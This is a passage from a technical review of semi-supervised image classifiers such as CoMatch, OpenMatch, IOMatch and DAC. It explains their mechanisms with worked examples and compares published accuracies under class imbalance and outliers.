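SimPro's accuracy is not far above chance and well below the supervised baseline of about 36% in the original FixMatch experiments. It collapses even on the balanced pool, where its initial assumption of equal class shares is correct. A few early mistakes probably shift the estimated shares, which then lead to more of the same pseudo-labels, though SimPro may also fit poorly with the new code. It is the most stable method in the comparison, varying by only 1.1 points over all nine pools, but also the least accurate. *Geometric Regularization for Long-Tailed Semi-Supervised Learning via Gaussian Feature Bridges*, from the same year, still calls SimPro a powerful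 state-of-the-art framework, which may be fair when more labels are available.

SAGE (Simplex Anchored Graph-state Equipartition), by Hou, Ma and colleagues, relies on similarities between images, which the team found more reliable than pseudo-labels. It does not estimate class frequencies. Its anchors are directions in the space of image features that stay fixed during training, spread out so that every pair is at the same angle. They are unrelated to ACR's preset mixes.

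SAGE describes each unlabelled image by the combination of anchors that best reproduces its features, and treats images with similar descriptions as neighbours. It then follows the links between neighbours for five steps, so two images can become related through others that resemble both, and trains the network to give related images similar features. This procedure does not depend on how many images each class has.

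SAGE also trains its main classifier only on real labels. That classifier supplies pseudo-labels to an auxiliary classifier, which SAGE discards after training. Wrong pseudo-labels can therefore affect the main classifier only through the features the two classifiers share. SAGE gives a pseudo-label less weight if its confidence, or its lead over the runner-up class, is below the recent average.

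These less prominent parts account for most of the gain. In tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a stripped-down version averaged 45.6%. Adding the auxiliary classifier, which protects the main one, raised the average by 4.0 points. Weighting the pseudo-labels added another 5.4, and using the similarities between images added 2.9. The similarities, which give the method its name, therefore account for less than a quarter of the improvement.

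SAGE's lead is also much smaller with more classes. On CIFAR-100 with four labels per class, SAGE averaged 37.6%, compared with 35.3% for CPG, 35.2% for ACR and 34.8% for FixMatch. Its average lead over ACR on CIFAR-10 was 17 points, but results with only 40 labels vary a lot between seeds, and ACR's standard deviation on the arbitrary pool is 10 points.

Hou, Ma and colleagues also added images from ten unknown ImageNet-127 classes to a skewed CIFAR-10 pool. SAGE reached 60.9% accuracy, and CaliMatch, which also tries to reject outliers, reached 56.1%. The comparison did not include ACR. Without the outliers, SAGE's accuracy was 62.4% on the long-tailed pool and 66.0% on the arbitrary one, so the outliers lowered it by 1.5 or 5.1 points, depending on which pool the test used.

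## CoMatch: checking pseudo-labels against similar images

CoMatch, from 2020, used similarities between images before SAGE did. It compares each pseudo-label with the labels and predictions of similar images before training on it. If the classifier calls a dog a cat but the image resembles those of other dogs, this comparison lowers the confidence in the wrong label.

### One training step

CoMatch has a feature extractor and two small output layers, or heads. The class head produces class probabilities, as in FixMatch. The embedding head turns the same features into an embedding, a list of 64 numbers scaled to length 1. The dot product of two embeddings measures their similarity, which is 1 if they are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. Li, Xiong and Hoi compare embeddings instead of features because the features are so closely tied to the class predictions that both would tend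 to contain the same errors.

On CIFAR-10, a step treats the unlabelled images as follows:

1. The class head predicts probabilities for a weakly augmented copy. CoMatch then aligns them to an even class mix.
2. The embedding head computes an embedding of the same copy. CoMatch compares it with a memory bank, which holds the embeddings and class probabilities of the last 2,560 weakly augmented images. Labelled images enter the bank with their given labels, and unlabelled images enter with their aligned predictions.
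3. CoMatch smooths the prediction by mixing in a little of what the bank holds for similar images.
4. If the largest smoothed probability is at least 0.95, the class head learns to predict the smoothed probabilities from a strongly augmented copy. FixMatch would round them to a single class.

The smoothing formula is

q = 0.9 × p + 0.1 × Σ aₖ pₖ

where p is the aligned prediction, pₖ is the set of probabilities stored with image k, and q is the pseudo-label. The weights aₖ are a softmax of the similarities:

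aₖ = exp(z · zₖ / 0.2) / Σⱼ exp(z · zⱼ / 0.2)

Here z is the image's own embedding and zₖ is a stored one. An identical stored embedding gets exp(5) ≈ 148 times the weight of an unrelated one.

The pseudo-labels also train the embedding head. CoMatch links two images in the batch if the dot product of their pseudo-labels is at least 0.8, which requires both to favour the same class with high confidence. These links form the pseudo-label graph. A second graph, the embedding graph, records how similar the embeddings of the images' strongly augmented copies are. The contrastive loss is the cross-entropy between the two graphs, after rescaling each image's links to add up to one. It pulls the embeddings of linked images together and pushes the others apart. Each image is also linked to itself, so the network learns to give two strongly augmented copies of the same image similar embeddings.

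Both additions help when the unlabeled pool matches the labeled data. Li, Xiong and Hoi trained CoMatch for 100 epochs on ImageNet with 1% of the labels and reached 57.1% accuracy. Removing the smoothing lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, and keeping only the links from each image to itself lowered it by 2.8. With 40 CIFAR-10 labels, the full method reached 93.1%, compared with 87.0% for FixMatch with alignment.

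### When neighbours stop a mistake

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and horse, and the class head gives a photo of a dog probabilities of 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01. FixMatch would train on it as a cat. Its closest neighbours in the bank are mostly dogs, and their weighted average is 0.10 cat, 0.85 dog and 0.05 horse. The smoothed cat probability is

0.9 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.874

This is below 0.95, so the class head doesn't train on the photo in this step.

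The neighbours have blocked the wrong label but haven't supplied the right one, since the smoothed dog probability is only 0.112. With a weight of 0.1, neighbours that are all dogs can change the label from "cat" to "dog" only if the original cat probability was below about 0.56. They can't always block a wrong label either. If the class head gives "cat" a probability of 0.999, the photo passes as long as the neighbours' average cat probability is at least 0.51.

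The graph can also undo some of the correction, because it doesn't use the 0.95 threshold. The dog's smoothed pseudo-label has a dot product of about 0.85 with that of a confidently classified cat (0.97, 0.02 and 0.01), which is enough to link the two images. The contrastive loss then pulls the dog's embedding towards the cats, so its neighbours may do less to correct its pseudo-label next time.

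### When neighbours confirm a mistake

Now suppose the pool contains many wolves, which belong to none of the three classes. The class head gives one of them a 0.96 probability of being a dog. Its nearest neighbours in the bank are other wolves, and the network's own stored predictions for them average 0.93 for dog. The smoothed probability is 0.864 + 0.093 = 0.957, so CoMatch accepts the wolf as a dog. The links in the graph then pull the wolves towards the real dogs.

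The neighbours here repeat the same class head's error, so their agreement is hardly independent evidence. In *Diversify and Conquer*, Kong, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained several FixMatch networks from the same starting weights and labelled images, but on different subsets of the pool. The networks disagreed much more about outliers than about images of known classes. A second network might therefore have exposed the error, but a memory bank filled by the same network is much less likely to do so.

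Li, Xiong and Hoi instead expect the smoothing to give outliers low confidence, and the contrastive loss to then push them away from the known classes. This works for an outlier whose neighbours have different labels. If a truck's neighbours are equal numbers of cats, dogs and horses, they give each class a probability of one third, and smoothing lowers even a prediction of 1.0 to 0.93. The argument fails for outliers that resemble one another and get the same wrong label.

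*SimMatch* (Zheng, You and colleagues, 2022) keeps only labelled images in the bank, so every stored label comes from a person and wolf images can no longer reinforce one another's "dog" labels. It smooths with the same weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and also trains the weak and strong copies of an image to have the same pattern of similarities to the labelled images. But the similarity weights still add up to one over the labelled images, and the ones most like a wolf are probably dogs. If these images give "dog" a probability of 0.9, the smoothed probability is 0.954 and the wolf still passes the threshold.

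### What the design assumes

Like FixMatch, CoMatch assumes that confident predictions are mostly right and that every image belongs to a known class. Its alignment also assumes that the classes are equally common in the pool. CoMatch also needs a memory bank with enough images of every class for the neighbours to be informative.

CoMatch's even target should help when the labels are imbalanced but the pool is balanced, because the target is then correct. If the pool is skewed, the target is wrong and the bank is skewed too. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.9 to every stored image of its own class and 0 to the rest. If its class has 256 entries, a tenth of the bank, they get 91% of the weight. If the class has only six entries, they get 17%. For an image of that rare class, even a correct prediction of 1.0 would drop to about 0.92 if its neighbours gave the class no other support, and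 CoMatch would discard it.

Clusters of similar outliers should pass, while isolated outliers should fail. Outliers also distort the alignment. Suppose half of a CIFAR-10 pool consists of outliers that the network calls dogs, and the other half is balanced. The average prediction is then 55% dog and 5% for each other class. A real dog with probabilities of 0.96 for dog and 0.04 for cat drops to 0.69 dog after alignment, and its neighbours' predictions can't raise it back above 0.95.

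The bank stores a wrong label with a probability of 1. With 40 labelled images, each appears about eight times among the 2,560 entries, so one mislabelled husky could affect the pseudo-labels of many similar dogs, though the bank's weight in each is only 0.1. Greyscale images should do less harm, since one of CoMatch's two strong augmentations already turns some images grey. These are predictions, as none of the experiments below tests CoMatch on wrong labels or corrupted images.

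### Unequal class frequencies

*RDA* (2022) includes the most direct test of imbalanced labels. The CIFAR-10 pool was balanced and the number of labels fixed, but the largest class had more and more of them. On balanced labels, CoMatch led FixMatch by 93.2% to 89.2% with 40 labels and by 94.6% to 93.1% with 100. With imbalanced labels, it fell further than FixMatch (accuracies in percent):

| Labels | Labels in the largest class | FixMatch | FixMatch with alignment | CoMatch | Rough limit if predictions follow the labelled mix |
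|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 85.7 | 71.2 | 60.3 | 70 |
| 40 | 20 | 76.5 | 47.9 | 39.5 | 42 |
| 100 | 40 | 93.0 | 56.8 | 52.8 | 51 |
| 100 | 80 | 71.6 | 34.2 | 26.9 | 24 |

This is the opposite of what an even target should produce. The last column, which is calculated, not measured, suggests why. If 80% of the labels belong to one class and alignment forces 80% of the predictions into it, most of those predictions must be wrong on a balanced test set, where the class makes up only 10%. The limit is the sum of the most that each class could contribute to accuracy. It isn't strict, because alignment only matches averages, but the results for both aligned methods follow it closely.

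*RDA* describes conventional alignment as assuming that labels and pool have the same class mix, so its version of CoMatch probably aligned to the labelled mix. The published CoMatch aligns to an even mix instead. The table is therefore good evidence that aligning to the wrong target is disastrous, but weak evidence about how CoMatch would do with its original target.

SimMatch, which copied CoMatch's even target, did much better in a similar test. *Towards Semi-supervised Learning with Non-random Missing Labels* (2023) used CIFAR-10 with a balanced pool, 20 labelled images in the largest class and one in the smallest. SimMatch reached 83.5% and FixMatch 56.3%. With 100 labelled images in the largest class, they reached 90.1% and 72.3%. The FixMatch results come from an earlier study, so part of the gap may reflect different code. But the gap is large, at 18 to 27 points, and it fits the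 prediction that an even target helps when the pool is balanced. The experiment did not include CoMatch.

*RDA* also tests the reverse case, with 40 balanced labels and an unlabeled pool whose largest class is 200 times the size of its smallest. The even target is wrong for this pool, whichever version of alignment the experiment used. CoMatch reached 38.9% accuracy and FixMatch with alignment reached 41.4%. Neither is far above the roughly 36% that Sohn and colleagues' supervised baseline reached with 40 labels, although *RDA* reports no supervised baseline.

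### Outliers in the pool

Li, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *IOMatch*, ran FixMatch, CoMatch and SimMatch side by side on open-set data. They labelled images from some classes of each dataset and used the rest of the training images, including those of the unlabelled classes, as the pool. The accuracies below, in percent, cover only test images of the known classes and average three seeds:

| Known classes | Outliers in the pool (approx.) | Labels per class | FixMatch | CoMatch | SimMatch |
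|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of CIFAR-10 | 40% | 4 | 81.6 | 86.1 | 79.8 |
| | | 25 | 92.9 | 92.6 | 90.1 |
| 20 of CIFAR-100 | 80% | 4 | 46.3 | 43.5 | 36.9 |
| | | 25 | 66.5 | 66.8 | 67.2 |
| 50 of CIFAR-100 | 50% | 4 | 48.9 | 43.2 | 51.5 |
| | | 25 | 68.8 | 67.9 | 69.7 |
| 80 of CIFAR-100 | 20% | 4 | 43.1 | 37.9 | 50.3 |
| | | 25 | 64.4 | 62.0 | 65.7 |
| 20 of ImageNet-30 | 33% | 13 | 52.5 | 62.9 | 64.2 |
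| | | 65 | 78.6 | 79.2 | 80.2 |

CoMatch's ten-point lead over FixMatch on ImageNet-30 with few labels is the clearest evidence that using similar images helps. Its 4.5-point lead on CIFAR-10 is less convincing because FixMatch's standard deviation there is 6.6 points.

On CIFAR-100 with four labels per class, CoMatch is behind FixMatch on every split. On a matched CIFAR-100 pool, *Class-Aware Contrastive Semi-Supervised Learning* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) lists CoMatch ahead, with 58.1% against 51.2%. Outliers may not have caused this reversal, because CoMatch's deficit is smallest, at 2.7 points, when they make up 80% of the pool, and is over five points when they make up only 20%.

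Another likely cause is the number of classes. A batch of 448 unlabelled images holds only four or five from each CIFAR-100 class, and Li, Xiong and Hoi warn that the graph needs a sufficient number from every class. They added a longer queue of past images for ImageNet but did not test CIFAR-100. Zheng and colleagues describe CoMatch as very sensitive to its settings, and say the best temperature and threshold vary between datasets. Li, Qi and colleagues took these settings from the original papers, so CoMatch may have been poorly tuned for CIFAR-100.

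To isolate the effect of outliers, Li, Qi and colleagues trained some methods with and without them. With 50 known CIFAR-100 classes and four labels per class, outliers lowered SimMatch's accuracy from 51.8% to 50.0% and FixMatch's from 45.6% to 43.9%. With 25 labels per class, SimMatch lost 4.0 points and FixMatch 3.8. SimMatch's lead therefore comes from its higher accuracy on clean data, and its use of neighbours gives no visible extra protection against outliers. The comparison leaves out CoMatch, and *IOMatch* reports no supervised baseline, so we can't tell from these results whether any of the three methods collapsed.

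We also can't tell from these results what alignment contributes. Li, Qi and colleagues switched it off for CIFAR-10 because they found it could reduce their method's accuracy there. They suspect that outliers disturb the average predictions. Yet with four labels per class, CoMatch, which uses alignment, had the best CIFAR-10 result of the three methods.

Li, Xiong and Hoi's evidence on outliers comes from STL-10, whose unlabeled pool contains them. With 1,000 labels, CoMatch reached 79.8% and FixMatch with alignment 66.5%. The gain is large, but they raised the contrastive loss weight from 1 to 5 for this dataset and had no clean version of the pool for comparison. In *SCOMatch*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2024) still count CoMatch and SimMatch among the methods that assume a pool without outliers.

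### An uncurated pool

Yang and colleagues tested CoMatch on Semi-iNat 2021, a collection of nature photographs with 9,721 labelled training images and 313,248 unlabelled ones. It combines strong class imbalance, unknown classes and a difference in source between the labelled and unlabelled images, and the study includes a supervised baseline. These are the accuracies in percent for networks trained from scratch:

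| Method | Accuracy | Difference from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 19.1 | – |
| MixMatch | 16.9 | −2.2 |
| CoMatch | 20.9 | +1.9 |
| FixMatch | 21.4 | +2.3 |

Unlike MixMatch, CoMatch did not collapse, but more than 300,000 extra images raised its accuracy by less than two points. Starting from a network pretrained on Semi-iNat images without labels, the baseline reached 35.0%, CoMatch 38.9% and FixMatch 40.3%. Yang and colleagues kept the random seed fixed, so the order of CoMatch and FixMatch could easily change with a different seed. They also chose FixMatch's threshold for this dataset but kept CoMatch's published settings.

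Contrastive learning itself doesn't seem to be the problem. When Yang and colleagues added a plain contrastive loss to FixMatch, which pushes every image away from all others and ignores pseudo-labels, accuracy on Semi-iNat rose from 21.4% to 27.7%. The same loss barely changed accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has no outliers or imbalance. Letting images with the same confident pseudo-label attract each other, and giving less weight to uncertain pairs, raised the Semi-iNat result to 31.2%. The same additions raised CoMatch only to 24.1%. CoMatch already had a contrastive loss, and perhaps its graph, which links images at lower confidence, had by then tied many unknown species to known ones.

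## When unlabelled images belong to none of the classes: OpenMatch and other outlier detectors

CoMatch can reject an unlabelled image only when the classifier's confidence is low, so it can mistake a group of similar outliers that all look like dogs for dogs. OpenMatch adds an outlier detector and gives FixMatch only the images that the detector accepts. The training data contain no labelled outliers, so Saito and colleagues train the detector on the labelled images of the known classes and then refine it on the unlabelled pool. This works well with enough labels, but with few labels the detector seems to discard many useful images, and OpenMatch performs far worse than plain FixMatch.

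### How OpenMatch recognises outliers

OpenMatch uses one feature extractor for both an ordinary softmax classifier, as in FixMatch, and a set of one-vs-all classifiers, one for each known class. If the known classes are cat, dog and horse, the dog classifier gives the probability that an image shows a dog as opposed to anything else. Unlike softmax probabilities, the one-vs-all probabilities don't have to add up to one across classes, so all three can be low for a photograph of a truck.

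On labelled images, the loss for the one-vs-all classifiers is

loss = −ln d(y) − ln(1 − max d(k))

where d(k) is the probability from the classifier for class k, y is the correct class, and the maximum runs over the other classes. Suppose a labelled photo shows a dog, and the one-vs-all probabilities are 0.80 for dog, 0.40 for cat and 0.10 for horse. The loss is −ln 0.80 − ln 0.60 = 0.22 + 0.51 = 0.73. Besides the dog classifier, only the cat classifier gets a correction, because it came closest to a false alarm.

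All the negative examples are images of other known classes. The dog classifier trains on cats and horses as examples of "not a dog", but never on a labelled truck. It has to generalise to give trucks a low probability.

Two further loss terms use the unlabelled pool. The entropy term, with a weight of 0.1, rewards one-vs-all probabilities close to 0 or 1. The soft consistency term takes two random crops of the same unlabelled image and penalises the squared difference between their one-vs-all probabilities. If two crops of a dog get dog probabilities of 0.45 and 0.60, the dog classifier's penalty is 2 × 0.15² = 0.045, with the factor of 2 because the formula counts both the probability and its complement. "Soft" means that OpenMatch doesn't round either prediction to a yes or no. Saito and colleagues argue that an outlier has no labelled images nearby, so a hard pseudo-label for it would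 be unreliable.

Saito and colleagues measured the effect of the consistency term using the AUROC, the chance that a random outlier gets a higher outlier score than a random image of a known class. Guessing gives 50%. On CIFAR-10 with 400 labels per class and FixMatch switched off, the consistency term raised the AUROC from 75.8% to 96.8%.

### Accepting or rejecting an image

For the first ten epochs, or 10,240 steps, the ordinary classifier trains only on labelled images, while the detector trains on all three of its loss terms. After that, OpenMatch re-sorts the whole pool every epoch, unlike methods that filter it once before training.

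If the ordinary classifier gives an unlabelled photo of a truck probabilities of 0.97 for horse, 0.02 for cat and 0.01 for dog, FixMatch would train on it as a horse. OpenMatch checks the one-vs-all classifier for horse, the winning class. If that classifier gives 0.20, which is below 0.5, OpenMatch rejects the photo for this epoch. It would still reject the photo if the one-vs-all classifier for cat gave 0.90, because it checks only the winning class.

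Accepted images then go through FixMatch as usual and still have to reach its confidence threshold of 0.95. OpenMatch draws FixMatch's batches only from accepted images, so rejected outliers take up no space in them.

Suppose an unlabelled photo shows a dog curled up on a sofa, and none of the labelled dogs is lying down. The ordinary classifier correctly gives "dog" 0.97, but the one-vs-all classifier for dogs gives only 0.45, so OpenMatch rejects a photo that FixMatch would have used with the correct label. The entropy term then pushes the 0.45 towards 0, because it moves every probability towards the nearer end of the scale. If another crop of the photo gets 0.60, the consistency term pulls the two values together at about 0.525, and the photo may pass next time. If every crop gets 0.30, the consistency term doesn't raise the score. The detector therefore has its own confirmation bias,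 which can keep lowering its scores for unusual dogs.

### From 7% error to below the baseline

In the original OpenMatch experiments, Saito and colleagues used the animal task from 2018, with vehicles as outliers making up about 40% of the unlabelled pool. With 100 labels per class, OpenMatch's error was 7.1%, compared with 13.7% for MTCF, 29.8% for FixMatch and 30.5% for the supervised baseline. OpenMatch's AUROC for detecting outliers was 99.7%, compared with 60.4% for FixMatch with the same kind of detector.

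The detector also recognised outliers from datasets that weren't in the pool. Its AUROC averaged 95.0% over four of these datasets, compared with 91.6% for a network trained on every known-class image with its true label. So the detector seems to learn something general from the pool.

RE-SSL, by He and colleagues, reports very different results. OpenMatch trained on 100 CIFAR-10 labels reached 71.3% accuracy with a clean pool, compared with 61.7% for the supervised baseline. Its accuracy fell to 60.6% with the smallest amount of outliers and 47.3% with the largest. OpenMatch was below the baseline at every level of contamination, so it collapsed by the definition used here. RE-SSL keeps the number of known-class images constant, so a shortage of them can't explain the collapse.

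The two experiments differ in at least four ways:

| | Saito and colleagues | RE-SSL |
|---|---|---|
| Labels per class | 50 to 400 | 20 |
| Known classes | Six animals | Airplane, car, bird, cat, deer |
| Outliers | Airplane, car, ship, truck | Dog, frog, horse, ship, truck |
| Outliers' share of the pool | About 40% | 50% to 83%, as apparently run |
| Backbone | Wide ResNet-28-2, 1.5 million weights | ResNet-50, over 20 million weights |

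The number of labels has the best evidence behind it. Two other teams reran the animal task with fewer labels than Saito and colleagues used (accuracies in percent):

| Labels per class | Supervised baseline | FixMatch | OpenMatch | Rerun by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26.8 | 85.6 | 47.3 | Kong and colleagues |
| 10 | 30.4 | 88.5 | 53.7 | Kong and colleagues |
| 25 | 34.5 | 92.4 | 61.8 | Kong and colleagues |
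| 25 | – | 91.9 | 54.9 | Wang and colleagues |
| 50 | – | 91.3 | 91.3 | Wang and colleagues |

OpenMatch beats the baseline in every setting that has one, so it doesn't collapse here. But with 25 labels per class, ignoring the outliers altogether would give results 30 to 37 points better. Between 25 and 50 labels per class, OpenMatch's accuracy jumps by 36 points and its AUROC rises from 62.5% to 99.4%. RE-SSL uses 20 labels per class, which is below the range where this jump occurs.

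The warm-up may explain some of this. It lasts ten epochs of 1,024 steps, with 64 labelled images per step, for a total of 655,360 labelled images. With five labels for each of six classes, the network sees each labelled photo about 22,000 times before OpenMatch first sorts the pool. The detector can fit those 30 photos perfectly and probably gives low probabilities to most other animals. With 50 labels per class, the detector has 300 photos to fit, and the network sees each one about 2,200 times.

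Having few labels doesn't always hurt OpenMatch this much. With 20 known CIFAR-100 classes and five labels per class, Kong and colleagues got 45.9% for OpenMatch and 46.9% for FixMatch. Perhaps the one-vs-all classifiers do better with 19 other classes as negative examples than with five.

The choice of outliers is another possible explanation. Saito and colleagues warn that OpenMatch can struggle with outliers that resemble the known classes. Animals and vehicles are easy to tell apart, whereas RE-SSL's outliers include dogs, which look like cats, and trucks, which look like cars. But when He and colleagues added 5,000 images from one outlier class at a time, OpenMatch did better with these lookalikes, reaching 63.6% with dogs and 64.2% with trucks, but only 54.6% with frogs and 56.6% with ships. Perhaps a truck mislabelled as a car does little harm because its features are useful for recognising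 cars anyway, while frogs get spread over several classes, but no experiment tests this.

Contamination can explain the fall from 60.6% to 47.3%, but not the first drop, which came when outliers made up half of the pool, only a little more than in the original tests.

None of these studies varied the backbone alone. Bae and colleagues ran OpenMatch with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where it beat the supervised baseline by about five points with 60% outliers, so a large backbone doesn't by itself make OpenMatch fail. It may still be a poor match for 100 labels and tiny images. In RE-SSL, OpenMatch does poorly even without outliers. It reached 36.7% on a clean CIFAR-100 pool, against 42.2% for the baseline, and 5.2% on a clean ImageNet-100 pool. Outliers can't explain those results, so either the detector rejects good images or the settings don't suit the task.

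### A weak baseline in the original comparison

The tie at 50 labels per class also casts doubt on how much OpenMatch improves on FixMatch when it does work. At that label count, Saito and colleagues reported errors of 43.2% for FixMatch and 10.4% for OpenMatch, while Wang and colleagues got 8.7% for both. The two papers report fairly similar errors for OpenMatch and differ mainly on FixMatch.

It is hard to tell what went wrong with the first FixMatch run. Saito and colleagues used two unlabelled images per labelled one, to save computation, while Wang and colleagues used four and Kong and colleagues seven. Kong and colleagues also report the best test accuracy from any epoch, which would hide a late decline. FixMatch may well peak early on a pool like this and then get worse as more vehicles pass the threshold.

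In other reruns, OpenMatch also leads FixMatch by about a point when labels are plentiful. With 60% outliers, Bae and colleagues report 86.2% for OpenMatch and 85.5% for FixMatch on CIFAR-10, and 65.7% and 64.7% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 baseline was 77.0%, close to the 2018 experiment's result with 400 labels per class. Both methods are robust in these tests.

Results from reruns of OpenMatch also vary. On ImageNet-30 with 65 labels per class, Kong and colleagues got 63.5%. Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Gradient Rectification for Safe Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning*, got 86.7% with the same class split and backbone. The 23-point gap between two careful reruns suggests that OpenMatch is quite sensitive to implementation details.

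### Keeping the doubtful images

Several later methods try to repair the detector, and they mostly agree on what is wrong with it. Kong and colleagues call the problem over-rejection, and Wang and colleagues call it overtrusting, meaning that the detector's boundary fits the few labelled images too closely. Refining the detector on the unlabelled pool can't fix this, because the refinement starts from the same bad boundary.

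IOMatch, by Li, Qi and colleagues, gives each image a probability of being an outlier instead of making a hard decision. It multiplies each class probability from the ordinary classifier by the one-vs-all probability for the same class, and assigns the remaining probability to an extra class, "outlier". For the dog on the sofa, suppose the ordinary classifier gives 0.97 for dog, 0.02 for cat and 0.01 for horse, and the one-vs-all classifiers give 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. The products are 0.437, 0.006 and 0.001, which leaves 0.556 for "outlier". A second classifier learns from these combined targets, so the photo can still help to train the features even when it is unclear whether it belongs to one of the classes.

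The drawback is that the sofa dog now counts more as an outlier than as a dog. Chen, Shao and colleagues argue that such mistakes push the network away from what it has learned about the class. Still, in the reruns by Kong and colleagues, IOMatch reached 90.1% on the animal task with five labels per class, against 85.6% for FixMatch and 47.3% for OpenMatch.

Oddly, IOMatch doesn't seem to need a good outlier detector to classify the known classes accurately. With 25 labels per class, Wang and colleagues measured 93.0% accuracy on those classes but an AUROC of 53.5%, barely better than guessing. This may be unfair to the method, because the AUROC depends on which of IOMatch's outputs serves as the outlier score. FixMatch, with an AUROC of 37.4% and an accuracy of 91.9%, shows more clearly that high accuracy on the animals doesn't require recognising the vehicles in this task.

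### Giving outliers their own labels

SCOMatch, by Wang and colleagues, builds on the observation that ordinary semi-supervised learning avoids the overtrusting problem because every class has some labelled examples from the beginning. It therefore finds labelled examples for the outlier class too. At each step, it adds to a queue the unlabelled image in the batch whose highest known-class probability is lowest. The queue holds eight images per known class (48 on the animal task), and once it is full, each new image replaces the oldest. The network trains on the queued images as if a person had labelled them "outlier", and one classifier covers both the known classes and the outlier class.

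The short queue limits the damage from early mistakes, because a wrongly chosen dog leaves after 48 steps. But the design assumes that the pool contains outliers. If the pool had none, every image in the queue would be a known-class image with a wrong label, most likely an unusual one like the sofa dog.

Wang and colleagues report 94.1% accuracy on the animal task with 25 labels per class, 39 points above OpenMatch but only 2.2 above FixMatch. In an ablation, replacing the single classifier with separate ones for the known classes and for outliers lowered accuracy from 94.4% to 90.5%, below FixMatch.

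Wang and colleagues report that SCOMatch reached 54.2% accuracy on TinyImageNet with 30% outliers, 16 points above OpenMatch. When Bae and colleagues tested it on the same dataset with the same share of outliers, it reached 44.1%, behind OpenMatch at 46.9% and FixMatch at 46.1%. In their tests, SCOMatch was also behind both on CIFAR-100 but ahead of both on CIFAR-10.

### Calibrating the detector

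Bae and colleagues found that OpenMatch's detector is overconfident. On CIFAR-100, its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 34 percentage points. CaliMatch uses held-out labelled images to correct this during training. Suppose the network is right on only 80% of the held-out images to which it gives a confidence of about 0.97. Labelled training images with that confidence then get a target of 0.80 instead of 1, which trains the network to be less confident. CaliMatch corrects both the ordinary classifier and the detector this way. It accepts an unlabelled image if the products described for IOMatch add up to more than 0.5 and the corrected confidence is above 0.95.

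CaliMatch made modest but fairly consistent improvements over OpenMatch. With 60% outliers, it reached 87.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 68.6% on CIFAR-100, gains of 1.4 and 2.9 points. On ImageNet the gain was 1.2 points.

CaliMatch probably improves on OpenMatch mainly because it gives known-class images fewer overconfident pseudo-labels, not because it detects outliers better. On CIFAR-10, removing the detector's calibration lowered accuracy only from 87.62% to 87.57%, while removing the classifier's calibration lowered it to 86.5%, almost OpenMatch's level. Calibrating the detector added 1.6 points on CIFAR-100, but CaliMatch's F1 score for finding outliers, which combines the share of outliers caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was slightly lower than OpenMatch's (0.687 compared with 0.696).

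CaliMatch also requires held-out labelled images. With five labels per class, there would be hardly any to hold out, so it is not an obvious fix for over-rejection.

### Disagreement as a sign of an outlier

Networks trained on different parts of the pool tend to disagree about outliers. Diversify and Conquer (DAC), by Kong and colleagues, uses this disagreement without training several networks. It puts ten classifiers, or heads, on one feature extractor and trains each as in FixMatch. An added loss penalises statistical dependence between the heads' predictions, which pushes them to differ wherever the labels allow it.

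The consensus score for an image averages exp(−distance) over all pairs of heads, where the distance is the sum of the absolute differences between two heads' class probabilities. Two heads that agree completely score 1. If one gives "dog" a probability of 1 and the other gives "cat" a probability of 1, the distance is 2 and they score exp(−2) = 0.135. DAC rescales these scores and chooses a cut-off automatically. Images above the cut-off get full weight. An image below it gets the weight (score / cut-off)^1.5, so one at half the cut-off gets a weight of 0.35, whereas OpenMatch would have given it zero.

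The signal comes from training on the pool and doesn't depend on how well a detector fits the labelled images. Kong and colleagues compared it with the other methods in one codebase (accuracies in percent, with labels per class in the column headings):

| Method | Six CIFAR-10 animals, 5 | 50 CIFAR-100 classes, 10 | 20 ImageNet-30 classes, 13 | Semi-iNat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 26.8 | 35.2 | 30.1 | 12.1 |
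| FixMatch | 85.6 | 59.8 | 72.7 | 13.9 |
| CoMatch | 86.9 | 58.8 | 82.7 | 16.2 |
| OpenMatch | 47.3 | 54.1 | 55.8 | 12.2 |
| IOMatch | 90.1 | 64.1 | 83.9 | 14.5 |
| DAC | 89.7 | 65.4 | 84.4 | 17.7 |

On Semi-iNat, a dataset of uncurated nature photographs, OpenMatch scored only 0.1 points above the baseline, which was hardly enough to justify using the method.

DAC and IOMatch improve on FixMatch everywhere in the table. But on ImageNet-30, DAC leads CoMatch, which doesn't try to detect outliers, by only 1.7 points. Like CoMatch, DAC trains its features with a memory bank of similar images. In the ablation on ImageNet-30, adding the memory bank raised accuracy from 75.3% to 82.3%, and the soft weights for doubtful images added another 2.1 points. So better features probably account for more of DAC's gain than its handling of outliers does.

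Kong and colleagues admit that DAC is sensitive to the weight of the loss that separates the heads. That loss also pushes the heads' predictions apart on images from known classes, which is a bigger problem when there are few classes.

### Comparing gradients instead of images

Another group of methods examines the gradient of each loss, the change it would make to the network's weights, rather than the images. If the change from the unlabelled loss would make the network worse on labelled images, something is probably wrong with the pseudo-labels.

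Fix-A-Step, by Huang and colleagues, makes this check at every step. It drops the unlabelled gradient when it points against the labelled one, and otherwise uses both. It also mixes labelled and unlabelled images with mixup. This gave little protection in RE-SSL, where He and colleagues measured 66.2% accuracy on the clean CIFAR-10 pool and 50.9% at the heaviest contamination, well below the baseline. The clean figure is doubtful, since its standard deviation is eight points and some of the paper's tables give 62.2%. The fall was clearer on CIFAR-100, from 44.8% to 24.1%, against a baseline of 42.2%.

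Chen, Shao and colleagues offer a possible reason. They compared the gradients of unlabelled images with the direction that true labels would give. Outliers' gradients were mostly at right angles to that direction, so they acted like random noise. The gradients that pointed directly against it came mainly from difficult images of known classes with wrong pseudo-labels. A check that rejects opposing gradients would therefore catch dogs on sofas labelled as cats but miss many of the trucks, because a gradient at nearly a right angle is about as likely to pass as to fail. This explanation fits Fix-A-Step's results in RE-SSL, but nobody has tested it there.

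Their own method, geometric gradient rectification, removes only the part of the unlabelled gradient that opposes the labelled one. With g_s for the labelled gradient and g_u for the unlabelled one, the rule when they conflict (when g_u · g_s is negative) is

corrected g_u = g_u − (g_u · g_s / |g_s|²) × g_s

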